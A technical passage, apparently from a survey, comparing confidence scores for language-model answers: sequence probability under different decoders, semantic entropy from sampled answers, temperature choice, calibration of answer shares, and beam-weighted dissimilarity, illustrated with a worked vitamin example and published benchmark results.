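The zero-one rule also works with meanings, where the score is the probability of the most probable meaning. Aichberger and colleagues call this maximum cluster probability, and it is 0.50 for the vitamin question. They leave testing it to future work, because finding the most probable meaning generally requires generating several answers and it is unclear whether an approximation exists that needs less computation. The 0.50 is the model's confidence in vitamin K, so a system that still returns "Vitamin C"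 should treat it as evidence against that answer.

### Reported and sampled probabilities

Even for a single string, the probability a server reports may differ from the probability it used to sample the answer. According to Moslonka and colleagues, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and OpenAI's API typically report log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, a system would return "Vitamin C" 54% of the time but report a probability of 40%.

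Reporting probabilities at T = 1 is usually an advantage for a confidence score. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero, at which the top token has probability 1 at every step. If servers reported temperature-adjusted probabilities, every greedy answer would get a perfect score. Reporting at T = 1 also keeps scores comparable when a developer changes the temperature.

An unadjusted probability can mislead anyone who wants to know how often the system will give an answer. With top-p sampling at p = 0.6, the vitamin system never returns "K", but a server reporting unadjusted probabilities would still list it at 0.20. A developer comparing reported probabilities with the frequencies of random draws needs to know whether both refer to the same distribution.

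### Nine decoders compared

The comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues, in which each decoder supplied both the returned answer and its score, covers sequence probability and token entropy. Besides greedy decoding and beam search, the nine deterministic methods included:

- diverse beam search, which divides the beam into groups and penalises overlap between them;
- contrastive search, which penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones;
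- contrastive decoding, which subtracts the token scores of a smaller, weaker model;
- two versions of Frustratingly Simple Decoding, which penalises tokens that the text so far makes predictable;
- DoLa and SLED, which adjust the model's predictions using its earlier layers to make the output more factual.

Contrastive search is the most important of these for the results. From the k most probable tokens, it chooses the token v with the highest value of

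(1 − α) × p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − α × (greatest similarity between v and any earlier token).

Similarity here means how close the model's internal representations of the tokens are, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 and similarity 0.9 scores 0.22, while one with probability 0.4 and similarity 0.3 scores 0.26, so contrastive search picks the less probable token.

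The main experiment used three models tuned on human or AI preferences: Llama 2 7B Chat, a Llama 3 8B model trained with human feedback, and Zephyr 7B. The tasks were trivia questions, news summaries, German–English translation and Python programming. Some tasks had more than one quality measure, which gave seven PRR values for each model and decoder. The table shows PRR for sequence probability, multiplied by 100:

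| Results and decoder | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven results, greedy | 24.6 | 23.6 | 30.5 |
| Average of seven results, contrastive search | 24.5 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Average of seven results, beam search | 23.5 | 14.0 | 26.5 |
| TriviaQA only, greedy | 63.0 | 20.8 | 64.9 |
| TriviaQA only, contrastive search | 63.7 | 16.9 | 65.2 |
| TriviaQA only, beam search | 63.6 | 22.9 | 53.3 |

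For Llama 2, the paper prints averages of 20.95 for greedy decoding, 21.55 for contrastive search and 18.65 for beam search. These don't match the seven results beside them. With the correct averages, greedy decoding is narrowly ahead of contrastive search. The printed averages for the other two models are correct.

On those two models, contrastive search leads by 0.4 and 1.0 points. The programming test has only 164 problems, and the standard deviation of its PRR is between about 5 and 10 points, enough to move an average over seven tests by roughly one point. Without that test, the lead shrinks to 0.1 on Llama 3 and grows to 1.2 on Zephyr. Hashimoto and colleagues also chose each method's best setting for each task and quality measure, whereas greedy decoding has no setting to choose. On trivia questions alone, contrastive search gained less than a point on two models and lost almost four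 on the third.

Beam search lowered the average PRR for all three models, but not on every task. For Llama 3, most of the drop came from translation, where PRR fell from 82.3 to 48.1 by one quality measure. On TriviaQA, beam search raised PRR slightly for two models and lowered it sharply for Zephyr. In additional tests on larger or newer models, it lowered PRR on TriviaQA for Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 2 13B. However, Llama 2 13B's average across tasks was higher with beam search (35.2) than with greedy decoding (30.2).

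Methods that change the token probabilities were riskier. On TriviaQA with Llama 2, DoLa had a PRR of 61.2, close to that of greedy decoding, but contrastive decoding had 16.0 and SLED had −12.7. Contrastive decoding greatly improved some translation results for Llama 2, but its PRR averaged −19.1 on Llama 3.

Token entropy gave a similar ranking of the three decoders in the table, with contrastive search first and beam search last on every model. On trivia questions with greedy decoding, token entropy was a weaker confidence score than sequence probability for Llama 2 (49.1 against 63.0) and Zephyr (53.8 against 64.9). The two scores were almost equal for Llama 3.

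Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also report in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the performance of uncertainty scores is often unstable across configurations. They attribute this to the scores being derived from the model's behaviour.

### Repetition and altered probabilities

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that contrastive search helps because repetition makes a model overconfident. Once a phrase has appeared, the model tends to assign it a higher probability the next time, so a repetitive answer can get a high score even if it is wrong. They measured repetition by the share of distinct words and word pairs in an output, and this share was generally highest with contrastive search.

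The individual results fit this explanation only loosely. On TriviaQA with Llama 3, contrastive search raised the share of distinct words from 0.703 to 0.740, but PRR fell. With Zephyr, switching from greedy decoding to beam search also reduced repetition, raising the share from 0.734 to 0.754, but PRR fell by more than 11 points. Repetition may matter more in long outputs, but it does not explain the results on trivia questions.

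They explain the beam search result by saying that beam search changes the probabilities from which they compute the scores. For Zephyr on TriviaQA, the average negative log-probability rose from 15.8 with greedy decoding to 41.5 with beam search. This is surprising because a higher value indicates a less probable answer, and beam search is meant to find more probable ones. One possible reason is length, since common implementations rank finished answers by length-normalised probability and may prefer a longer answer with a lower total probability. The software may also have recorded something other than the model's own probabilities. That must have happened with SLED, whose average on TriviaQA is −1,721, because a true negative log-probability can't be below zero. Rescoring every output with the unmodified model would separate the effect of choosing different text from the effect of recording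 different numbers.

The answers' low Rouge-L scores also raise doubts about the comparison. On TriviaQA, greedy answers averaged 11.4 out of 100 for Llama 2 and 5.8 for Llama 3. Scores this low suggest that the replies were long, so part of the PRR may come from the length bias that Rouge-L shares with sequence probability.

### The effect of training stages

Hashimoto and colleagues also asked whether the best decoder depends on a model's stage of training. They compared three versions of Llama 3 8B. One had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Another had further training with human feedback. The third had direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

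Beam search gave good PRR in more cases for the model with only supervised fine-tuning than for the one trained with human feedback. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that human feedback makes token probabilities overconfident, so that beam search finds poor answers with high scores. But beam search also made the fine-tuned model's answers much worse. Average Rouge-L on TriviaQA fell from 53.0 to 17.1, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 48.2% to 7.9%. Because the answers changed so much, the higher PRR doesn't show that beam search produced a better confidence score for answers a user would want.

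The effect of human feedback on PRR depended on the task. PRR fell on trivia questions and tended to rise in translation. This is compatible with earlier findings that such training harms calibration, because PRR does not measure calibration.

Direct preference optimisation improved PRR in fewer cases than human feedback did. Hashimoto and colleagues point to a "squeezing effect", in which training on rejected responses pushes probability toward the token that is already most likely. If answers the model was unsure of end up with nearly the same high probability as answers it was sure of, the score no longer separates them. But the two preference-trained models come from different projects, so other differences in their training could also explain the result.

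## Agreement among randomly drawn answers

The probability of a single string doesn't include the probability of other wordings of the same answer. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning counts those wordings together. This doesn't require token probabilities, so it also works with hosted models that return only text.

### From draws to a score

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the best-known score of this kind, semantic entropy. Computing it takes three steps:

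1. The model draws M answers to the question at random, often ten.
2. A second, smaller model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. A formula turns the sizes or probabilities of the groups into one number.

The second step groups two answers together if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a small model trained to label a pair of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They placed the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. The procedure compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group, so ten draws need at most 45 comparisons, and far fewer when most answers agree. In a check against 300 hand-labelled answers, the entailment test was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational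 questions about given passages.

If p(c | x) is the total probability of all strings with meaning c, semantic entropy is

SE(x) = − Σ p(c | x) × log p(c | x), summed over every meaning c.

The vitamin example has four meanings, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, so its semantic entropy is 1.01 nats (one nat, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits). The entropy over its five strings is 1.35 nats. The extra 0.34 nats come from uncertainty about whether to write "Vitamin K" or "K", which doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

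A real system has to estimate these probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a discrete version that replaces p(c | x) with the share of draws in each group. Suppose ten draws give "Vitamin C" four times, "Vitamin K" three times, "K" twice and "Vitamin D" once. "Vitamin K" and "K" mean the same thing, so the groups have sizes 4, 5 and 1, and the estimated entropy is 0.94 nats.

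Formulas that use token probabilities need more care. Kuhn and colleagues' printed formula averages −log p(c | x) over the groups found, weighting each group equally. Applied literally to all four meanings of the vitamin example, it gives 1.90 nats instead of 1.01. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that adds up the probabilities of the draws in each group and divides by the total for all draws. If repeated strings stay in the sum, this counts probability twice, because probable strings already turn up more often. With many draws, "Vitamin C" would get 0.54 instead of 0.40. Counting each distinct string once avoids the problem. In McCabe and colleagues' experiments, the probability-weighted groups and the simple shares were nearly identical on average. Farquhar and colleagues also found that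 the discrete version performed about as well as the standard one.

Grouping answers by meaning can fail even when every answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate groups and semantic entropy wrongly flagged the question as uncertain.

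### A score for the question and a score for one answer

Semantic entropy describes the question. It is 1.01 nats for the vitamin question whether the system returns "Vitamin C", "Vitamin K" or "Vitamin D". A system that has to decide whether to show one particular answer may do better with a score for that answer. The simplest is the share of draws that agree with the returned answer ŷ:

agreement(ŷ) = (number of draws that mean the same as ŷ) / M.

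Dissimilarity generalises this to partial agreement. Let s(y, ŷ) be a similarity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that an entailment model gives to one answer following from the other. Fadeeva and colleagues define dissimilarity as the expected value of 1 − s(y, ŷ) when the model draws y at random. The usual estimate averages over the draws:

Û(ŷ | x) = (1/M) × Σ (1 − s(yᵢ, ŷ)), summed over the M draws.

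If the similarity s is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, dissimilarity is one minus the agreement. The true dissimilarity is 0.60 for "Vitamin C", 0.50 for "Vitamin K" and 0.95 for "Vitamin D". With a graded similarity, "1998" and "1 October 1998" could count as partly agreeing.

The two kinds of score can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the answers to one question have two possible meanings with probability 0.5 each, and another question has a returned answer with probability 0.6 and eight alternatives with probability 0.05 each. The first question looks safer by semantic entropy (0.69 nats versus 1.50), but the second looks safer by dissimilarity (0.4 versus 0.5). If the probabilities are accurate, dissimilarity gives the right order, because the second question's returned answer is more likely to be correct.

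Fadeeva and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which scores for a specific answer outperformed other scores that use random draws. Both kinds are still used. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes semantic entropy and also semantic density, which measures how much probability the model gives to answers close in meaning to the greedy answer.

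### Results from 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, drawing ten answers per question. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the drawn answers had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of distinct meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

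They counted an answer as right if its Rouge-L score exceeded 0.3, a threshold lenient enough to accept "Vitamin C" when the reference is "Vitamin K". They report that stricter criteria, including exact matching, did not change their conclusions.

Farquhar and colleagues moved to models tuned to follow instructions and to answers of a full sentence, where wording varies more. They used Llama 2 Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct at 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct at 7 billion. The models answered trivia, general knowledge, biomedical and search questions, as well as mathematical word problems, without any supporting passage. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, AUROC was:

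- 0.790 for semantic entropy;
- 0.698 for P(True), with worked examples in the prompt;
- 0.691 for entropy over strings, using length-normalised probabilities;
- 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal representations.

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while P(True) seemed to improve with size.

The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one draw and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next. Repeated draws expose these errors but not errors the model makes every time.

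### How many draws are enough

The share of M draws that agree with an answer has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the true probability of agreement. For "Vitamin C" at T = 1, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten draws, so shares from 0.2 to 0.6 would be unremarkable. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

This noise can put two questions in the wrong order. Suppose the returned answer has a true agreement of 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on another. If a tie counts as half correct, five draws per question rank the two correctly 73% of the time, ten draws 81% and fifty draws 98%. Lamb and colleagues still found that AUROC changed little between 5 and 25 draws. This is probably because many pairs of questions differ in agreement by more than 0.2. Kuhn and colleagues likewise concluded that fewer than 20 draws are often enough, although semantic entropy's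 lead over length-normalised string entropy kept growing as they added draws.

Small samples also make discrete semantic entropy too low on average, because they miss rare meanings. Each of the two rare meanings in the vitamin example has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten draws. With ten draws, the estimate averages 0.86 nats, compared with the true value of 1.01.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch, and their corrections carry over. The Good–Turing method uses f₁, the number of meanings that appear exactly once. It estimates that the next draw has probability f₁/M of bringing a new meaning, which leaves C = 1 − f₁/M for the meanings already seen. The Chao–Shen estimator then scales each observed share p̂ by C and gives more weight to meanings that a sample could easily have missed:

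H = − Σ C p̂ × log(C p̂) / (1 − (1 − C p̂)^M), summed over the observed meanings.

For draws in groups of 4, 5 and 1, C is 0.9 and the corrected entropy is 1.09 nats, against 0.94 without the correction.

McCabe and colleagues measured the bias with five instruction-tuned models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, treating the semantic entropy from 100 draws as the true value. Their correction, which better estimates how many meanings exist, had the lowest error for all five models on all four question sets. The gain was largest on BioASQ, a biomedical set with up to 15 reference answers per question, where the mean squared error of ten-draw estimates fell from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83.

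However, better entropy estimates improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones only slightly. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) tested several corrections to the entropy estimate on five models of up to 32 billion parameters. Most separated the answers slightly better than ordinary semantic entropy, but five of the corrections, including a new one, had overall AUROCs within 0.00055 of each other. They differed much more in how accurately they estimated entropy. On simulated data with more equally likely categories than draws, the James–Stein estimator had an average error of 1.35, compared with 0.49 for the new one. AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, so a correction that raises all the estimates can leave it almost unchanged.

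The best score in that experiment is a soft count of meanings, not an entropy estimate. It is computed from the entailment probabilities between every pair of draws. If those probabilities are all 0 or 1, the count equals the number of groups. Otherwise, it may not be a whole number. The same count was among the top three scores in McCabe and colleagues' earlier study. Its success suggests that partial similarity between answers carries useful information that hard grouping discards.

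Recent work still uses the simple discrete form, but on different scales. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measures entropy in bits over five draws, so its scores run from 0 to 2.32. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of draws, which puts every score between 0 and 1. The division is meant to make scores comparable across sample sizes, but it doesn't. Two equally likely meanings have an entropy of about 0.69 nats for any number of draws, so the divided score is about 0.43 with five draws, 0.30 with ten and 0.15 with a hundred.

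### Choosing a sampling temperature

In the vitamin example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2 makes "Vitamin C" less frequent and raises semantic entropy from 0.77 to 1.01 and then 1.19 nats. But separating right answers from wrong ones depends on how the scores of different questions change relative to each other. At a very low temperature, almost every question gets ten identical draws and a perfect score, while at a very high temperature, improbable strings make the answers appear to disagree even on easy questions.

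Kuhn and colleagues found that a middle temperature worked best on TriviaQA, where AUROC peaked at T = 0.5 for both semantic entropy and length-normalised string entropy. Earlier researchers had drawn answers at T = 1, which may have lowered some of their scores. Lamb and colleagues also obtained a gain with Qwen by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

The best sampling temperature depends on the model and the type of question. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best temperature for semantic entropy with Falcon 40B was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems. For Falcon 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, it was 1.0. Finding the best temperature requires graded answers for each new model and type of question, which a developer may not have.

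Their remedy is to vary the temperature between the draws for a single question:

1. Choose a lowest and a highest temperature, here 0.1 and 1.0.
2. Divide the range into as many equally spaced values as there are draws. Five draws give 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0.
3. Pick a temperature for each draw at random from these values, without replacement.
4. Generate one answer at each temperature and compute the usual score from the answers.

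The method draws five times from a set of five temperatures without repeating any, so every question uses each temperature once. Despite the method's name, only the order is random.

Cecere and colleagues tested it with Falcon 7B Instruct, Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ, and fewer from SVAMP, which is smaller. The models answered in sentences. One language model grouped the sampled answers by meaning, and another graded a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. Token probabilities were not available for the Llama model, so it was tested with only two scores, discrete semantic entropy and the number of meanings.

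They compared the method with three ways of fixing one temperature. The "oracle" is the temperature that gives the highest AUROC on the test questions themselves, which no one could know in advance. The "best on average" temperature is the one that works best on other models and question sets. The third baseline picks a temperature at random and averages the results of 100 such picks. The table shows how far AUROC fell below the oracle's, in per cent. The rows for individual scores are averages of the paper's detailed results:

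| Score | Mixed temperatures | Best on average | Random fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Number of meanings | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Entropy over strings | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| P(True) | 9.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| All results | 3.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Mixing temperatures beat the best-on-average temperature in 63% of cases and a random temperature in 72%. It can also beat the oracle, which is limited to one temperature. With Falcon 40B on SVAMP, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.750 with mixed temperatures, 0.746 with the oracle and 0.626 with the best-on-average temperature.

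Cecere and colleagues describe the result as statistical parity with the oracle, meaning that their test did not detect a difference. Some gaps are still large enough to matter. With Mistral on TriviaQA, discrete semantic entropy reached 0.753 with mixed temperatures and 0.814 with the oracle. Chance explains part of such a gap, because the oracle is the best of several noisy results on the same questions.

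Mixing temperatures is a reasonable default for the four scores that measure spread, but not for P(True), where a fixed temperature chosen at random did better. Falcon 7B's results for P(True) are hard to interpret because the score was often close to guessing or worse. Without that model, the fixed temperature still did better, with a shortfall of 5.5% compared with 7.1% for mixed temperatures.

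Mixing temperatures also means that an answer's share of the draws no longer estimates the model's probability for it. The expected share of "Vitamin C" over the five temperatures is 0.59, although the model gives it a probability of 0.40. A developer can use such shares to rank questions, but they are not probabilities of being right.

### When shares match accuracy

The case for reading shares as probabilities is stronger at T = 1. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question at that temperature and grouped them by meaning. They took the most common meaning as the answer and its share of the 50 as the confidence. For the vitamin question, the expected result is vitamin K with a confidence of 0.50.

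Language models learn to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious why the shares of whole meanings should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the reference text. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. On these questions, it could multiply the probability of every string with the top meaning by the same factor and rescale, so that the meaning's total falls to 0.6. The average loss would fall by

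[−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3] − [−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4] = 0.023 nats per question.

Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can learn to make it. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. It conjectures that ordinary training reaches this state, and supports this with partial proofs and experiments.

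To lower the total probability of "Paris" answers, the model has to adjust its output from the first token, so before generating any words it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted good calibration for models that have only gone through pretraining and that answer directly. They didn't expect good calibration to be guaranteed after training on rewards or preferences, which doesn't minimise the same loss, or when a model reasons at length before reaching an answer it couldn't have predicted at the start.

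More than 650 experiments, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely confirmed this. The experiments used two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of math questions. Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

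Comparing three versions of Mistral 7B helps to identify the cause. The pretrained model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further with direct preference optimisation was much worse calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

Reasoning before answering made models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems, and pretrained models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common final answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of the draws produced it. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to Qwen 2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. The model tended to be well calibrated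 where the add-on predicted well.

These results are for 50 draws, and using fewer inflates the confidence estimate. If two meanings are equally likely, the more common one gets an average share of 0.56 in fifty draws but 0.62 in ten, because one usually comes up more often by chance. Commercial assistants are trained in ways that tend to break calibration, so an 80% share of their draws shouldn't be treated as an 80% chance of being right without a check on graded questions. The share may still rank their answers well.

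### Comparison with cheaper scores

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared agreement with cheaper scores on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct at a temperature of 0.7. Their agreement score is the average similarity between all pairs of five draws, so it describes the question and not a particular answer. They also tested CoCoA, which multiplies the returned answer's negative log-probability by its dissimilarity to ten draws. The table shows AUROC on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), questions about passages (SQuAD), trivia and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K):

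| Score | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model, one answer | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Agreement among five separate draws | not reported | 0.758 | 0.793 | not reported |
| Probability of the answer | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| CoCoA, ten draws | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.786 |

The answer's probability did better than agreement among draws on both datasets for which the paper reports both measures. Using CoCoA to combine that probability with ten draws raised AUROC by at most 0.014, and lowered it by 0.052 on mathematics. One weakness of CoCoA is that its score is a product, which becomes zero when all the draws agree perfectly with the answer, however improbable that answer was.

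The comparison covers only one small model and 310 to 500 questions per set for these three scores. The returned answers also differ between tests. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 51% in the agreement test and 61% in the answer probability test, so the two AUROCs don't describe the same errors. CoCoA and answer probability are easier to compare because their accuracies are within a percentage point of each other. As a complete system, CoCoA was useful for selective prediction. Accepting only trivia answers with a rescaled score above 0.8 kept 53% of the answers and raised accuracy from 61% to 87%.

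Larger comparisons have produced conflicting results about which kind of score is better. Aichberger and colleagues found that the greedy answer's probability did slightly better than semantic entropy. In McCabe and Huang's tests, the soft count of meanings and two corrected entropies, all computed from random draws, ranked above the greedy answer's probability. The choice of baselines may also explain part of the early enthusiasm for semantic entropy. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, it beat string entropy by 0.10, but that string entropy was computed from length-normalised probabilities. Their main comparison left out the raw probability of the greedy answer, which takes less computation and often performs better.

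Drawing random answers is most clearly worth the extra computation when a provider withholds token probabilities. When those probabilities are available, they provide a score without further sampling, so ten draws are only worthwhile if they improve on that score. Fadeeva and colleagues report that on short questions, 30–50% of the ten draws repeat an earlier one.

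## Beam search as the source of alternative answers

Random draws repeat each other less often when the answer is longer. Fadeeva and colleagues measured this for Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The repeat rate was 30–50% when the greedy answer was two to four tokens long, and it fell to about 17% at eight tokens or more.

If a developer can see only text, repeated answers are informative because an answer's frequency is the only evidence of its probability. If the developer can also see token probabilities, a second copy of "Vitamin C" takes as much computation as the first and adds no information. Ten sampled answers to the vitamin question contain only 3.7 different strings on average.

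Random draws can also miss a likely answer. For one trivia question in the paper, "tuberculosis" was the second most likely answer, with a probability of 0.15. It didn't appear in any of the ten draws, while "cancer", the most likely answer, appeared four times. Ten draws miss an answer with a probability of 0.15 about 20% of the time.

Fadeeva and colleagues therefore take the alternative answers from beam search. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Beam Search Sampling and Semantic Consistency Analysis*, Bouchekir, Faghih and Beyene (2025) had already grouped beam search answers by meaning to detect factual errors. Fadeeva and colleagues added a way to weight the beams, an analysis of the error and a broad comparison with random draws.

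### Weighting the beams

Beam search of width M returns M different token sequences, b₁ to b_M, and their probabilities. Each sequence appears once, whether its probability is 0.40 or 0.004, so a plain average would give improbable answers too much influence. In the vitamin example with M = 4, the beams are "Vitamin C", "Vitamin K", "K" and one of the two strings with probability 0.05. If the system returns "Vitamin C", three of the four beams disagree with it, so a plain average would put its dissimilarity at 0.75, but the true value is 0.60.

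The remedy is to weight each beam by its share of the beams' total probability, m:

m = p(b₁ | x) + … + p(b_M | x)

wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / m

Û_beam(ŷ | x) = Σ wᵢ × (1 − s(bᵢ, ŷ)), summed over the M beams.

The four beams have a total probability, or beam mass, of 0.95. The estimate is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.579, close to the true value of 0.60.

Fadeeva and colleagues also used the same weights in CoCoA and in two scores based on the similarity between every pair of answers. One of these, eccentricity, gives each answer coordinates based on these similarities, placing similar answers close together, and measures the returned answer's distance from the weighted centre. The other averages the squared distances from the returned answer to each alternative.

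### Variance against bias

The average dissimilarity between the returned answer and M random draws is correct in expectation but varies from run to run. Its variance is σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the dissimilarity for a single draw. For "Vitamin C", σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the average over four draws has a standard error of √(0.24/4) = 0.245.

Beam search gives the same beams every time, apart from small rounding differences between runs, so its estimate has no variance. It has a bias instead, because it leaves out every answer outside the beams. Let μ_in be the average dissimilarity of the answers inside the beams and μ_out that of the answers outside, both weighted by probability. The true dissimilarity is m × μ_in + (1 − m) × μ_out, while the beam estimate is just μ_in. The difference is

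U − Û_beam = (1 − m) × (μ_out − μ_in).

The bias is therefore small if the beams miss little probability, or if the missing answers disagree with the returned one about as much as the beams do. In the vitamin example, the bias is 0.05 × (1 − 0.579) = 0.021. Random sampling would need about 540 draws to get its standard error that low.

| Beams or draws, M | Beam mass | Beam estimate (true value 0.60) | Beam error | Standard error of random draws |
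|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.22 |

Beam search with one beam produces the greedy answer, which is also the returned answer, so the dissimilarity between the two is always 0. A single randomly sampled answer sometimes differs from the returned one.

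Beams have the lower mean squared error whenever

(1 − m) × |μ_out − μ_in| < σ/√M.

A developer can't check this directly, because there are far too many strings outside the beams to compute μ_out. Fadeeva and colleagues offer a simpler condition that uses only the beam mass, m > 1 − 1/(2√M). For ten beams, the threshold is 0.842. With Gemma 3 4B, they found that only 22.7% of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions met the condition. The share was 40.9% for two-token answers, 12.7% for four tokens and 2.2% for six or more.

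The simpler condition doesn't guarantee that beams do better. The proof replaces σ with 1/2, its largest possible value, but a guarantee has to hold for the smallest possible σ. Suppose ten beams have a total mass of 0.90 and all agree with the returned answer, while every other string disagrees. The beam estimate of dissimilarity is 0 and the true value is 0.10, so the error is 0.100. Ten random draws have a standard error of √(0.09/10) = 0.095, which is slightly smaller, even though the beam mass is well above the condition's threshold of 0.842.

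A valid condition is easy to derive. The overall variance can't be smaller than the part that comes from the difference between the two groups of answers, so σ² ≥ m(1 − m)(μ_out − μ_in)². Substituting this into the exact condition gives

m > M/(M + 1),

which is 0.909 for ten beams. The paper doesn't give the share of questions above that level, but it can't be more than 22.7%.

### Why beams can win with less probability

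Most questions fall short of both thresholds, but the thresholds are set for the worst case. Suppose the beam mass is only 0.6, the missing answers are 0.3 more dissimilar than the beams, and σ is 0.5. The beam error is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is smaller than the standard error of ten random draws, 0.16.

Separation also depends only on how a score ranks the questions. Beams tend to underestimate dissimilarity, because the answers they miss usually differ more from the returned answer than the beams do. An equal underestimate on every question would leave the ranking unchanged, but random errors raise the estimate on some questions and lower it on others, which changes the ranking.

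But the bias varies between questions and is worst when an answer has many improbable rivals. Suppose the returned answer to one question has probability 0.30, the other nine beams have 0.05 in total, and the remaining 0.65 is spread over thousands of strings. If every other string disagrees with the returned answer, its true dissimilarity is 0.70, but the beam estimate is 0.05/0.35 = 0.14. On another question, the returned answer has probability 0.60, one rival has 0.35, and the other eight beams have 0.03 in total. Under the same assumption, the true dissimilarity is 0.40 and the beam estimate is 0.39. The beam estimates would rank the first answer as safer, although the model is twice as likely to give the second.

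One of the paper's examples resembles the first question. Gemma was asked "who plays charlie in the santa clause movies?" and answered "Tim Allen", who plays Charlie's father. The right answer is Eric Lloyd. "Tim Allen" had a probability of 0.318 and no other answer had more than 0.017, so the ten beams had a total probability of only about 0.40. Dissimilarity was 0.313 with beams and 0.427 with random draws, so beams made the wrong answer look more reliable. Beam search did find "Eric Lloyd", in tenth place, but its probability of 0.004 meant it barely affected the score.

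The beam mass, m, can at least help detect this problem. Dissimilarity lies between 0 and 1, so the true value is between m × μ_in and m × μ_in + (1 − m). With four beams, this range is 0.55 to 0.60 for the vitamin question, but 0.12 to 0.73 for the Santa Clause question. With random draws, the probability of unseen answers is unknown, so methods such as McCabe and Huang's have to estimate it.

### Results on six models

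Fadeeva and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The questions came from six sets:

- TriviaQA and Web Questions, which the models answered from memory;
- CoQA and HotpotQA, which come with passages to read;
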